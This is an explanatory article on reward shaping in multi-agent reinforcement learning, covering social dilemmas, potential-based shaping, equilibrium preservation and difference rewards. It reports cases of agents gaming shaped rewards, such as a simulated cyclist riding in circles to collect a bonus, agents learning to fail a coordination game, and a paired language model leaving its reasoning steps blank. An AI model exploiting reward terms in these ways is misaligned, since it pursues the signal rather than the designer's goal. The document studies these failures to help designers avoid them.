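# Reward reshaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning and how it changes what agents optimise

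## What does it mean to reshape the rewards of several learning agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

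r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37.

Reward shaping adds a term to the reward to steer learning. For example, a designer training a robot to cross a room might give it a small extra reward for each metre it moves toward the door. When several agents learn together, designers often add a social term, which depends on the other agents' rewards, actions or situation. They usually do this because agents trained only on their own rewards tend to do badly as a group. Understanding why, and what the social term changes, requires a few ideas from game theory.

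### Several learners at once

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of moving from one state to another given all the agents' actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. If all the reward functions are identical, the agents form a team. If the rewards always sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Social terms matter most in the mixed-motive games between these extremes, where the agents' interests partly conflict.

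A lone agent in a fixed environment has a best policy. An agent in a Markov game has a best policy only relative to what the others are doing, and the others are learning too. Game theorists therefore ask which combinations of policies are stable. Write Vᵢ for agent i's expected return, πᵢ for its policy and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else. A combination π* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

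Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*).

In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, but the outcome can still be bad for every agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the classic example, two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the reward for the agent choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
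|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent facing a cooperator gets a reward of 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each agent gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

A game with this kind of tension is a social dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) give four conditions for one in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The table meets them all. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (3 against 1), cooperating with a defector (3 against 0), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (twice 3 is more than 5 plus 0). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed (5 for exploiting a cooperator is more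 than 3 for mutual cooperation) or fear (1 for mutual defection is more than 0 for cooperating alone). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. The stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, has only fear. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there, but so is mutual defection.

A table with two actions is a Markov game with a single state, and few real tasks are that simple. In most of them, cooperation is a property of a whole policy, such as how often an agent attacks its rivals. Leibo and colleagues therefore sorted trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones, played them against each other, and entered the average returns in a table like the one above. Their two video-game-like environments, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pack, both reduced to a prisoner's dilemma. But they also found a factor that encouraged cooperation in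 one environment and discouraged it in the other. So a payoff table shows the incentives in a game but may not show how hard each behaviour is to learn.

### Environment reward, shaped reward and intended objective

The word "reward" is often used for three different things. The environment reward is what an agent receives from the task itself. The shaped reward is the environment reward plus whatever the designer has added, and agents are trained to increase it. The intended objective is what the designer wants from the system, whether or not any reward reflects it.

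In city traffic, the environment reward, the shaped reward and the city's goal can all differ. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning routing games* (2025) studies self-driving cars that learn which route to take. Each car's environment reward is the negative of its own travel time. The shaped reward adds a term for the car's marginal cost, which is the extra travel time its choice of route causes for traffic as a whole. The city may also want something that neither reward measures, such as quiet residential streets.

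In general form, for agent i,

shaped rewardᵢ = environment rewardᵢ + c × social termᵢ,

where the coefficient c sets how heavily the social term weighs. The main kinds of social term are these:

- **Prosocial reward:** a share of what the other agents earn, or of the group's average.
- **Inequity aversion:** a penalty for earning less than others, or more.
- **Social value orientation:** a penalty for straying from a chosen ratio between one's own reward and the others' average.
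- **Difference reward:** the group's score minus the score it would have had without the agent's contribution.
- **Social influence:** a bonus for actions that change what other agents do.
- **Reputation and norms:** a penalty for contributing more or less than the group's average, or a bonus for punishing what the group punishes.
- **Peer rewarding:** rewards or penalties that the agents themselves hand to one another.

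*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the traditional rule for shaping as training on the shaped reward and judging the result by the environment reward alone. This rule is sound because shaped rewards can change when behaviour does not. For example, if the other agent's reward is added to each agent's own, two defectors who each received 1 now each receive 2, even though they act the same way.

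But the rule assumes that the environment reward is the right standard, and Bahrpeyma notes that in many practical tasks it is only an imperfect proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this with one reward function for the designer's preferences and another, which only approximates the first, for the agent to optimise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also covers the case where the goals belong to the designer rather than the learner, and where the designer may observe things that the agent never sees. In a multi-agent system, this mismatch is often the reason for shaping, because each agent's environment reward covers only that agent, while the designer cares about the group. A good social term brings the shaped reward closer to the intended objective than the environment reward was.

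### Two purposes of shaping

Designers shape rewards either to help agents learn a behaviour that was already best or to make a different behaviour best. These aims are easy to confuse because in both cases the designer adds a term to the reward and hopes performance improves.

The older purpose of reshaping rewards is to help agents learn. The reward for crossing the room may come so late that the robot never finds it by chance, and extra rewards along the way speed up learning. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies and the equilibria unchanged. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, make the more general point that when an agent is limited in what it can achieve, its designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

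When several agents learn together, a bonus that helps them learn can also help them reach the better of two equilibria. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) gives an example with four appliances, in which the game has two equilibria and only one is best for the whole system. Agents trained without a bonus drifted toward the worse equilibrium. Adding the bonus led them to the better one more often, and in the paper's payoff table it did not change which outcomes were pure-strategy equilibria (equilibria in which no agent randomises).

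This kind of help is not available in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. A designer who wants the agents to cooperate has to change the game. The table below shows the game after adding c times the other agent's reward to each agent's own.

| Own action, other's action | Environment reward | Shaped reward, c = ½ | Shaped reward, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
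| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

At c = 1 the change works as intended. Cooperating gives a higher reward than defecting against both a cooperator (6 versus 5) and a defector (5 versus 2), so both agents cooperate. At c = ½, cooperating is better against a defector (2.5 versus 1.5), but defecting is better against a cooperator (5 versus 4.5). In the only pure-strategy equilibria, one agent cooperates and the other exploits it, even though the designer wanted to make both agents kinder.

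A designer who adds a reward term to make a different behaviour best changes the agents' objective on purpose, but the same term may also change it in ways that nobody wanted. Changing the objective also makes experiments harder to interpret. Bahrpeyma warns that an apparent gain from shaping in a multi-agent system may come from changing the underlying game rather than from solving the original one faster. Even if the designer intended to change the game, a higher score then does not show that the agents have become better at the original task.

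### Whose objective is it?

What counts as an unwanted change depends on who is doing the designing.

A company that owns every robot in a warehouse can set all their rewards, and it cares about total output. If one robot gives up its own score so that another can work faster, the company loses nothing.

Reward shaping can leave the builder of a single agent worse off when that agent meets strangers' agents. Suppose an agent trained with c = 1 meets a selfish agent in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates and the stranger defects, so its shaped reward is 5 but its environment reward is 0. A selfish agent would have received an environment reward of 1. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to shaping in general. They argue that adopting a social term may not be rational for an independent, self-interested party, and that the source of the extra reward is often left unexplained.

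Someone who sets rules for a whole population, such as a regulator or marketplace operator, usually cannot edit the reward functions inside other people's agents, but can change the payoffs from those agents' choices through fines, fees or enforceable contracts. Willis and colleagues use contracts in which agents commit in advance to pass on part of their earnings. The contract creates no new reward, and each agent can remain as selfish as before about what it ends up with.

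### Measures of group success

Even a designer who owns every agent and wants only "the good of the group" has to decide what that means. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, hold that no single number can adequately track a system with mixed incentives, and they report several. Let N be the number of agents, T the length of an episode in steps, and Rᵢ the sum of agent i's environment rewards over the episode, without discounting. E[…] denotes an average over episodes. Three of their measures apply to most games:

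- **Collective return:** U = E[ (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T ]
- **Equality:** E = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ) / ( 2N Σᵢ Rᵢ )
- **Sustainability:** S = E[ (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N ], where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward

Collective return is the group's total. The division by T makes no difference when all episodes have the same length. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same and falls to 1/N when one agent earns everything. This range applies when earnings are positive, but heavy fines can push equality outside it. Sustainability is high when agents keep collecting rewards late in the episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that strips an orchard at an even pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100, and a group that picks steadily to the end scores about 500.

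One of these measures can improve while another worsens, as in the prisoner's dilemma with c = ½. Without shaping, both agents defect, the collective return is 2 and equality is 1. With shaping, one agent exploits the other, which raises the collective return to 5 but lowers equality to 0.5, the minimum for two agents. A designer who measured only the collective return would consider the shaping a success.

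The same thing happens in richer environments, and without any social term. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained selfish agents to gather apples that grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. The agents could also "tag" one another with a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Things went well for about 900 episodes. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard every time, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had been moving at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to tag each other, which left fewer of them in the orchard at any time. Total reward and sustainability both ended slightly above where they had begun, but peace, a measure of how many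 agents are free of the beam, fell steadily as they rose. In another experiment, only one agent in twelve could tag. It took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more reward than the rest. Inequality was also higher on maps whose layout let agents shut others out.

Whether these orchards were well run depends on how much one minds the fighting. Du and colleagues find that researchers studying mixed-motive games agree that collective return is important but have little consensus on how else to measure cooperation. One measure they mention, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the reward of the worst-off agent. The choice of measure can determine whether a game counts as a social dilemma at all. Under the definition that Willis and colleagues use, a game is a social dilemma only if an agent that switches to cooperation always raises the group's score.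 The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition if the score is the total reward, which rises from 2 to 5 to 6 as the agents switch one after the other. It doesn't if the score is the worst-off agent's reward, because the first switch lowers that from 1 to 0.

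## When can a reward be added without changing what the agents should do?

A bonus meant only to speed up learning should not change the best policy. An early experiment with a bicycle showed that this is harder to achieve than it looks.

### The cyclist that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they gave the agent a bonus for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and could ride the rest without a penalty.

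Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, the final step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first position to the goal earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

If the agent also receives a bonus of 3 for each step to the right between positions, the straight ride earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1 and returns the bicycle to where it was. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, while reaching the goal ends the rewards, so it can collect more reward by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal.

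Discounting can hide this fault without removing it. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal is worth about 103, so the agent still heads for the goal. At γ = 0.999, the values are about 501 and 106, so the agent does better by going back and forth.

Subtracting 3 from the reward for each step left fixes this. A step right and a step left then earn 2 − 4 = −2 in total, the same as under the original reward.

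### Potential-based shaping

The same cure works in any environment. Give every state s a fixed score Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ by taking action a, add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the row of positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The action a does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bonus depends only on where the agent was and where it is now. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

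One way to prove it is to add up the bonuses. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, it collects

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later potential except the last. After T steps, what remains is

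γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to nothing as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent has no say in where it starts. For every policy π and every starting state s, therefore,

shaped Vπ(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s).

The added reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters in practice because a learner rarely finds the exact optimum. A policy that falls 2 short of the best shaped return also falls 2 short of the best original return.

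The theorem does not specify which potential to use. Ideally, a state's potential is the best return achievable from it, because the agent can then choose well by looking only at its next shaped reward. But the agent is still trying to learn those returns, so designers approximate them. In one of the tests by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid, receiving a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the return from the remaining journey. Potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

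Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, though only in a limited sense. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a version of the argument for several agents, but an example with one agent and three states is enough to show how it works. Suppose the agent can go from the first state to the third either directly or through the second. If a bonus is not potential-based, its total can differ between two such routes. Suppose it is 4 higher on the detour. One can then build an environment where the direct route earns a task reward of 2 and the detour earns nothing. The direct route is better by 2 on task reward alone, but adding the bonus makes the detour better by 2.

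For any bonus that is not potential-based, there is some task in which adding it changes what the agents should do, though the designer's own task may not be one of them. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless, and a designer who knows something about the environment may find other safe additions. Without such knowledge, only a potential-based bonus is guaranteed to be safe.

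### Where the episode ends

The proof relied on the discounted potential of the last state going to zero. In practice, training episodes end at a goal or a time limit, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. Its value depends on the state where the agent finishes, which the agent can influence.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the goal with no reward, although the bonus has exactly the form that the theorem requires.

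Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. This applies even when a time limit ends the episode in a state that keeps its usual potential whenever the agent passes through it. In the row of positions, the reward for the final step is then 100 − 9 = 91, and the straight ride totals 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as before shaping.

A flat bonus of 1 per step doesn't change what the agent should do in a task that never ends, because the bonus is potential-based (set Φ to −1/(1 − γ) everywhere). In a task with an ending, the same bonus gives the agent a reason to delay the ending.

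### A head start for the learner

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how potential-based shaping can help learners that keep a table of values, even though it never alters the ranking of policies. The shaping bonus has the same effect as changing the table's initial values. Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and corrects it a little after every step. Suppose one Q-learner starts with zeros in its table and receives the shaping bonus, while another receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections throughout training.

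The two learners' value tables always differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action available in s. A learner that picks actions by comparing their values therefore behaves the same with either table. The potential acts as an initial guess that experience then overwrites, so it can speed up or slow down learning depending on how good the guess is.

The equivalence is exact when values are stored in a table, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks. He describes experiments with deep networks in which adding the same constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, though in theory it should have made no difference. He also cites work that found settings in which potential-based shaping substantially hurt performance. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that a particular learner will find that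 policy, or find it quickly.

### From one agent to many

When several agents learn together, an added reward should preserve the set of Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping does this.

The proof needs only one step beyond the single-agent case. If the policies of all the other agents are held fixed, those agents become part of agent i's environment, so the cancellation works as before and agent i's return shifts by −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever policy it adopts. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. Shaping shifts an agent's returns from its current policy and from any alternative by the same amount, so it does not change which is higher. The shaped game and the original therefore have the same equilibria.

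The number of agents that receive the bonus does not matter. Lu and colleagues allow each agent its own potential. They also show that the potential-based form is necessary for preserving equilibria in the same limited sense as for preserving optimal policies.

However, the guarantee is weaker for multiple agents than for one. A single agent's optimal policies all earn the same return, so it makes little difference which one the agent finds, but equilibria can differ greatly in value. In the stag hunt, for example, potential-based shaping preserves both the good equilibrium and the bad one, and the learners may end up in either.

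### The same equilibria, a different result

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small coordination game. Two agents each choose between actions a and b. The first agent's opening move decides whether the pair goes to a safe state, where both receive 9, or to a risky state, where they must choose again. They receive 10 if their second choices match and −10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risk and matching on either action. Taking the risk and failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better to play safe.

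The agents learned independently by Q-learning, without discounting, for 100,000 episodes, and the experimenters repeated each condition 100 times. They compared three conditions:

- **No shaping:** the agents reached the best equilibrium in 72% of runs.
- **A good potential:** the starting state had a potential of 5, the risky state 10 and the successful match 15, with 0 elsewhere. The agents reached the best equilibrium in 100% of runs.
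- **A bad potential:** the 15 went to the failed match instead of the successful one. The agents reached the best equilibrium in 0% of runs and settled on the safe option.

Devlin and Kudenko attribute the differences to exploration. While the agents' second choices are still close to random, the risky state yields +10 about half the time and −10 the other half, so it averages 0, compared with a certain 9 for playing safe. An agent that settles on a choice too early will play safe, and then the pair never gets enough practice at matching. The good potential gives the first agent 5 for entering the risky state, and it immediately rewards a match and penalises a mismatch. The bad potential also attracts the first agent to the risky state but then encourages mismatches. After receiving −10 enough times, the first agent stops entering the risky state.

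The badly shaped agents settled after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped ones needed about 29,000. A designer who judged the potential by learning speed would therefore have chosen it over no shaping, and the agents would have missed the best outcome every time. The loss is small in this game, 9 instead of 10, but the theorem doesn't limit how large it can be in other games.

Even the bad potential never made the agents settle on −10, but a fourth condition did. Devlin and Kudenko gave the agents 5 for entering the starting state, 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for entering the failed match, and did not subtract these rewards when the agents left. Every episode includes the 5, so it can be left out when comparing totals.

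| Outcome | Environment reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 9 | 9 |
| Take the risk and match | 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Take the risk and fail to match | −10 | 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 |

With the entry bonus, failing to match is the best outcome for both agents, and they learned to do it consistently. The bonus created an equilibrium that the original game did not have, so a more capable learner would only have found it more reliably. The bad potential also led to a poor result, but it left the game's equilibria unchanged and steered the learners to a worse one. Better exploration or a different start could have prevented this.

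Giving a final state a nonzero potential can turn the first kind of failure into the second. Grześ takes the same game, ends each episode as soon as the agents reach an outcome, and gives the failed match a large potential M and every other state a potential of zero. Because the episode ends there, no later step subtracts M. The agents receive M − 10 for failing to match and 10 for matching, so any M above 20 makes failing to match an equilibrium.

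### Why a share of a partner's reward is different

Most social terms that designers use to encourage cooperation are not potential-based. For example, a share of a partner's reward depends on the agents' actions at each step, and in general no fixed score for states can reproduce it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agents start in one state, move once, and the game ends. If the final potential is zero, the only bonus potential-based shaping can add is −Φ(s₀), which is the same in all four cells of the payoff matrix. The table below compares this bonus, with Φ(s₀) = −2, to a bonus equal to the partner's reward.

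| Own action, other's action | Environment reward | With a potential-based bonus | With the partner's reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the potential-based column, defecting is still better by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, and no choice of Φ can change those margins. Adding the partner's reward does change them, because it adds unequal amounts (3, 5, 0 and 1) to the four cells.

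A designer might try to get round this by adding another step to the game and giving a high potential, say 10, to a state called "both cooperated". The agents would receive 10γ on arriving there. One step later they would lose 10 on leaving, which is also worth 10γ after discounting, so the loss would cancel the bonus for cooperating before the game ended.

In longer games, the difference appears when the agents return to a state they have already visited. Suppose two agents share an orchard that regrows, and after ten steps the trees and both agents are exactly as they were. A potential-based bonus adds the same discounted total for every such ten-step round trip. A share of the partner's reward adds more if the partner ate three apples along the way than if it ate none. An agent can therefore keep collecting extra reward by letting its partner eat, just as the cyclist did by circling. The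 designer may well want this, since the social term was meant to reward restraint. But the guarantee no longer holds, and the term will also reward any other behaviour that raises the partner's reward.

In some games, sharing rewards this way does not change what the agents should do. In a team game, where all the agents receive identical rewards, adding c times a partner's reward multiplies each agent's own reward by 1 + c, so the equilibria stay the same. In a two-player game where one agent's gain is the other's loss, it multiplies each agent's reward by 1 − c, which also leaves the equilibria unchanged if c is below 1. At c = 1 every outcome is worth zero to both agents, and above 1 each agent tries to lose. In mixed-motive games, which lie between these extremes, sharing rewards can make one outcome an equilibrium and stop another from being one.

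In those games, the effect of adding the partner's reward depends on how much of that reward the agent can affect. If the partner's reward depended only on the partner's own behaviour, adding it would not change what the agent should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's cooperation raises the partner's reward by 3 if the partner cooperates and by 4 if the partner defects. The social term makes the agent take those gains into account, and at c = 1 they are larger than the reward it gives up by cooperating.

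Potentials can still carry social information. For example, a designer could set Φ(s) to the group's expected return from state s. Agents would then receive an immediate signal whenever the group's prospects improved, which might guide them to a better equilibrium if the game has one. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes, de Cote and Littman, who used potential-based social shaping in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A shaped agent led an unshaped one to a pair of policies with a higher average reward. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in the repeated game because agents can respond to past defections. Potential-based shaping cannot make cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

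### Potentials that change during training

Everything so far assumed that the potentials stay fixed. In practice a designer may want to update them as the agents learn, for instance by using the agents' own improving estimates of how good each state is. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantees survive if the bonus uses the potential that each state had when the agent was there:

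F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time of arrival in s and t′ the time of arrival in s′. The amount added on arriving in a state is then still the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the sum cancels as before. The equivalence with initial values does not survive, because no table filled in before training can anticipate later changes to the potential.

Their experiments used potentials that never stopped changing. A single agent in a maze received a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step, and it still learned the shortest route, 41 steps, but more slowly. They then returned to the coordination game, this time with a safe payoff of 5. Unshaped agents learned the best equilibrium less than 10% of the time, and agents with random potentials learned it more often. Even when the random potentials strongly favoured the failed match, the agents never converged on it.

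In the 2011 experiment, unshaped agents reached the best equilibrium in 72% of runs, even though the safe option's higher reward (9 instead of 5) made it more attractive. Agents in the later experiment trained for only 500 episodes, compared with 100,000 in 2011, and quickly stopped exploring. The equilibrium a group reaches evidently depends heavily on training settings unrelated to the rewards.

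Two common practices break the cancellation. One is to fade out a potential-based bonus by multiplying it by a shrinking weight w. If the agent collects 5 for entering a state while w is 1 and leaves after w has dropped to 0, it keeps the 5. Bahrpeyma explains that the weight has to go inside the potential, which gives γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight on arrival. The other practice occurs in algorithms that learn repeatedly from stored steps, when they update the potential of a step's arrival state but not that of its departure state. The two potentials then no longer match.

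Researchers have also looked for guarantees for rewards beyond the classical form, mostly bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states. Bahrpeyma compares the main proposals, each of which depends on a condition that a designer would have to check.

| Method | What it preserves | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Time-varying potentials | Optimal policies, and equilibria among several agents | Each state's potential counts at its value when the agent was there |
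| Potential-based intrinsic motivation | Optimal policies in tasks that end | The bonus at each step does not depend on later actions |
| Generalised reward matching | Optimal policies in tasks that end | Corrections cancel every bonus in full by the end of the episode |
| Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping | Optimal policies, whether or not the task ends | Training settles on stable policies |
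| Potentials over the agent's whole history | A return that eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best | The potential is bounded and only rises during training |

Only the first of these includes a result about equilibria. The others concern a single learner, so they give no guarantee for systems with several learners.

Claims that a method preserves optimal policies need checking. Dynamic potential-based advice, a 2015 method, learned a potential from arbitrary advice, and its inventors claimed that it left optimal policies unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it could change them, and that correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit. Their alternative does not alter the reward. Instead, the advice influences which actions the agent tries, and this influence is gradually reduced to zero.

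In his review, Bahrpeyma found no method that both adjusted its bonus according to measured performance and provably preserved the optimal policies exactly, though he does not claim that such a method is impossible. A designer who raises the coefficient of a social term until the group's score looks good is also adjusting a bonus according to measured performance, and that bonus is usually not potential-based to begin with.

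## Why not simply give every agent the group's reward?

In the prisoner's dilemma, adding the partner's full reward to each agent's own gives both agents the group's total in every cell. A designer who owns all the agents and wants the highest group score, G, could simply give every agent G as its reward. An agent could then raise its own reward only by raising the group's score, so the best joint policy would be an equilibrium. As long as G measures what the designer wants, this reward expresses the intended objective exactly.

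However, agents often learn badly from a shared reward, and the trouble grows with the size of the group.

### Noise and lazy agents

Suppose 100 agents each choose at random whether to work or rest, and the group's reward, G, is the number who work. An agent that works adds 1 to G, but the number of workers among the other 99 varies with a standard deviation of about 5. To measure its own effect with a standard error of 0.5, the agent has to try each action about 200 times. The other agents are learning too, so the early trials go out of date.

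Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio. It is an example of "credit assignment", the general problem of working out which agent deserves credit for a shared result.

A shared reward can also teach some agents to do nothing, which is known as the "lazy agent" problem. Suppose one agent has learned a useful policy while its partner still acts almost at random. When the partner explores, it gets in the first agent's way and lowers the team's reward. The partner therefore learns to do nothing, even though with practice it could have raised the reward further.

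Language models trained in pairs can become lazy too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines pairs trained with ReMA, a method in which one model plans and the other carries out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning model often output blanks at intermediate steps, which left the work to the planner and led to wrong answers. It also had less influence on the rest of the solution than an untrained model did. Instructions that discouraged trivial responses helped only partly.

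### The difference an agent makes

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to pay each agent for the difference it makes to the group's score:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(without agent i).

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an early version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

For example, let two agents each choose target A or target B, and let G be the number of distinct targets they cover.

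| Agent 1, agent 2 | Shared reward G | G without agent 1 | Difference reward D₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When both agents go to the same target, each receives a shared reward G of 1 but a difference reward of 0, because the other agent would have covered that target anyway. If agent 1 then moves to the free target, G and agent 1's difference reward, D₁, both rise by 1.

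They always rise together in a one-shot game. Write a₋ᵢ for the other agents' actions. If agent i switches from action a to action b, the change in its difference reward is

[G(b, a₋ᵢ) − G(without i)] − [G(a, a₋ᵢ) − G(without i)] = G(b, a₋ᵢ) − G(a, a₋ᵢ).

The subtracted score depends only on the other agents, so it cancels when we compare one agent's actions. An agent can therefore gain under Dᵢ only where it could gain under G, and the two games have the same equilibria. Mannion, Duggan and Howley prove in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* that replacing G with Dᵢ preserves the reward ranking of an agent's actions in any state of a cooperative Markov game.

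The difference reward removes noise but doesn't solve coordination problems, because it keeps the equilibria of the shared-reward game, including the poor ones. If a target counted only when two agents visited it, an agent would get 0 for going there alone and 0 for staying away. As in the stag hunt, both agents could get stuck at the worse outcome.

"Without agent i" also needs a definition. A designer can remove the agent or replace its action with a default one. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* introduced a third option, the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average score over the agent's possible actions. If agent 2 is at A and agent 1 picks each target half the time, that average is 1.5. Agent 1 gets −0.5 for choosing A and +0.5 for choosing B, so the gap is still 1.

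Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on 100 agents, each of which decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set. The group's task was to bring the average error of the included devices as close to zero as possible. Agents that received the group's score struggled to learn and did worse than a simple search program. Agents that received the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 agents they beat the search by a factor of about twenty.

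Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that computing a difference reward requires either full knowledge of the reward function or a simulator that can replay the situation with a different action. They also trained a neural network to predict the group's reward for actions the agent did not take.

With language models, the designer can run the task again without one of the agents. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a Thinker wrote out some reasoning and a Solver then answered a mathematics question. The Thinker's credit was the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answered alone. The Solver answered alone without seeing the Thinker's output, so the Thinker could not raise its credit by lowering the Solver's solo score. The Solver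 had no matching test, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

In the main comparison, across four base models, this credit beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points on MATH500, the test closest to the training problems. But on AMC23, a set of competition problems, the effect ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. The method also used extra scoring runs, so the comparison did not control for computing effort.

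### When actions have later effects

The cancellation argument covers a single decision. Over several steps, an agent's earlier actions can change the score the group would later achieve without that agent.

Suppose that at the first step a keeper can open the gate to an orchard, which lowers the group's reward by 1. At the second step, a picker collects 10 apples if the gate is open and none if it is shut. With a shared reward and no discounting, the keeper gets 9 for opening the gate and 0 for leaving it shut.

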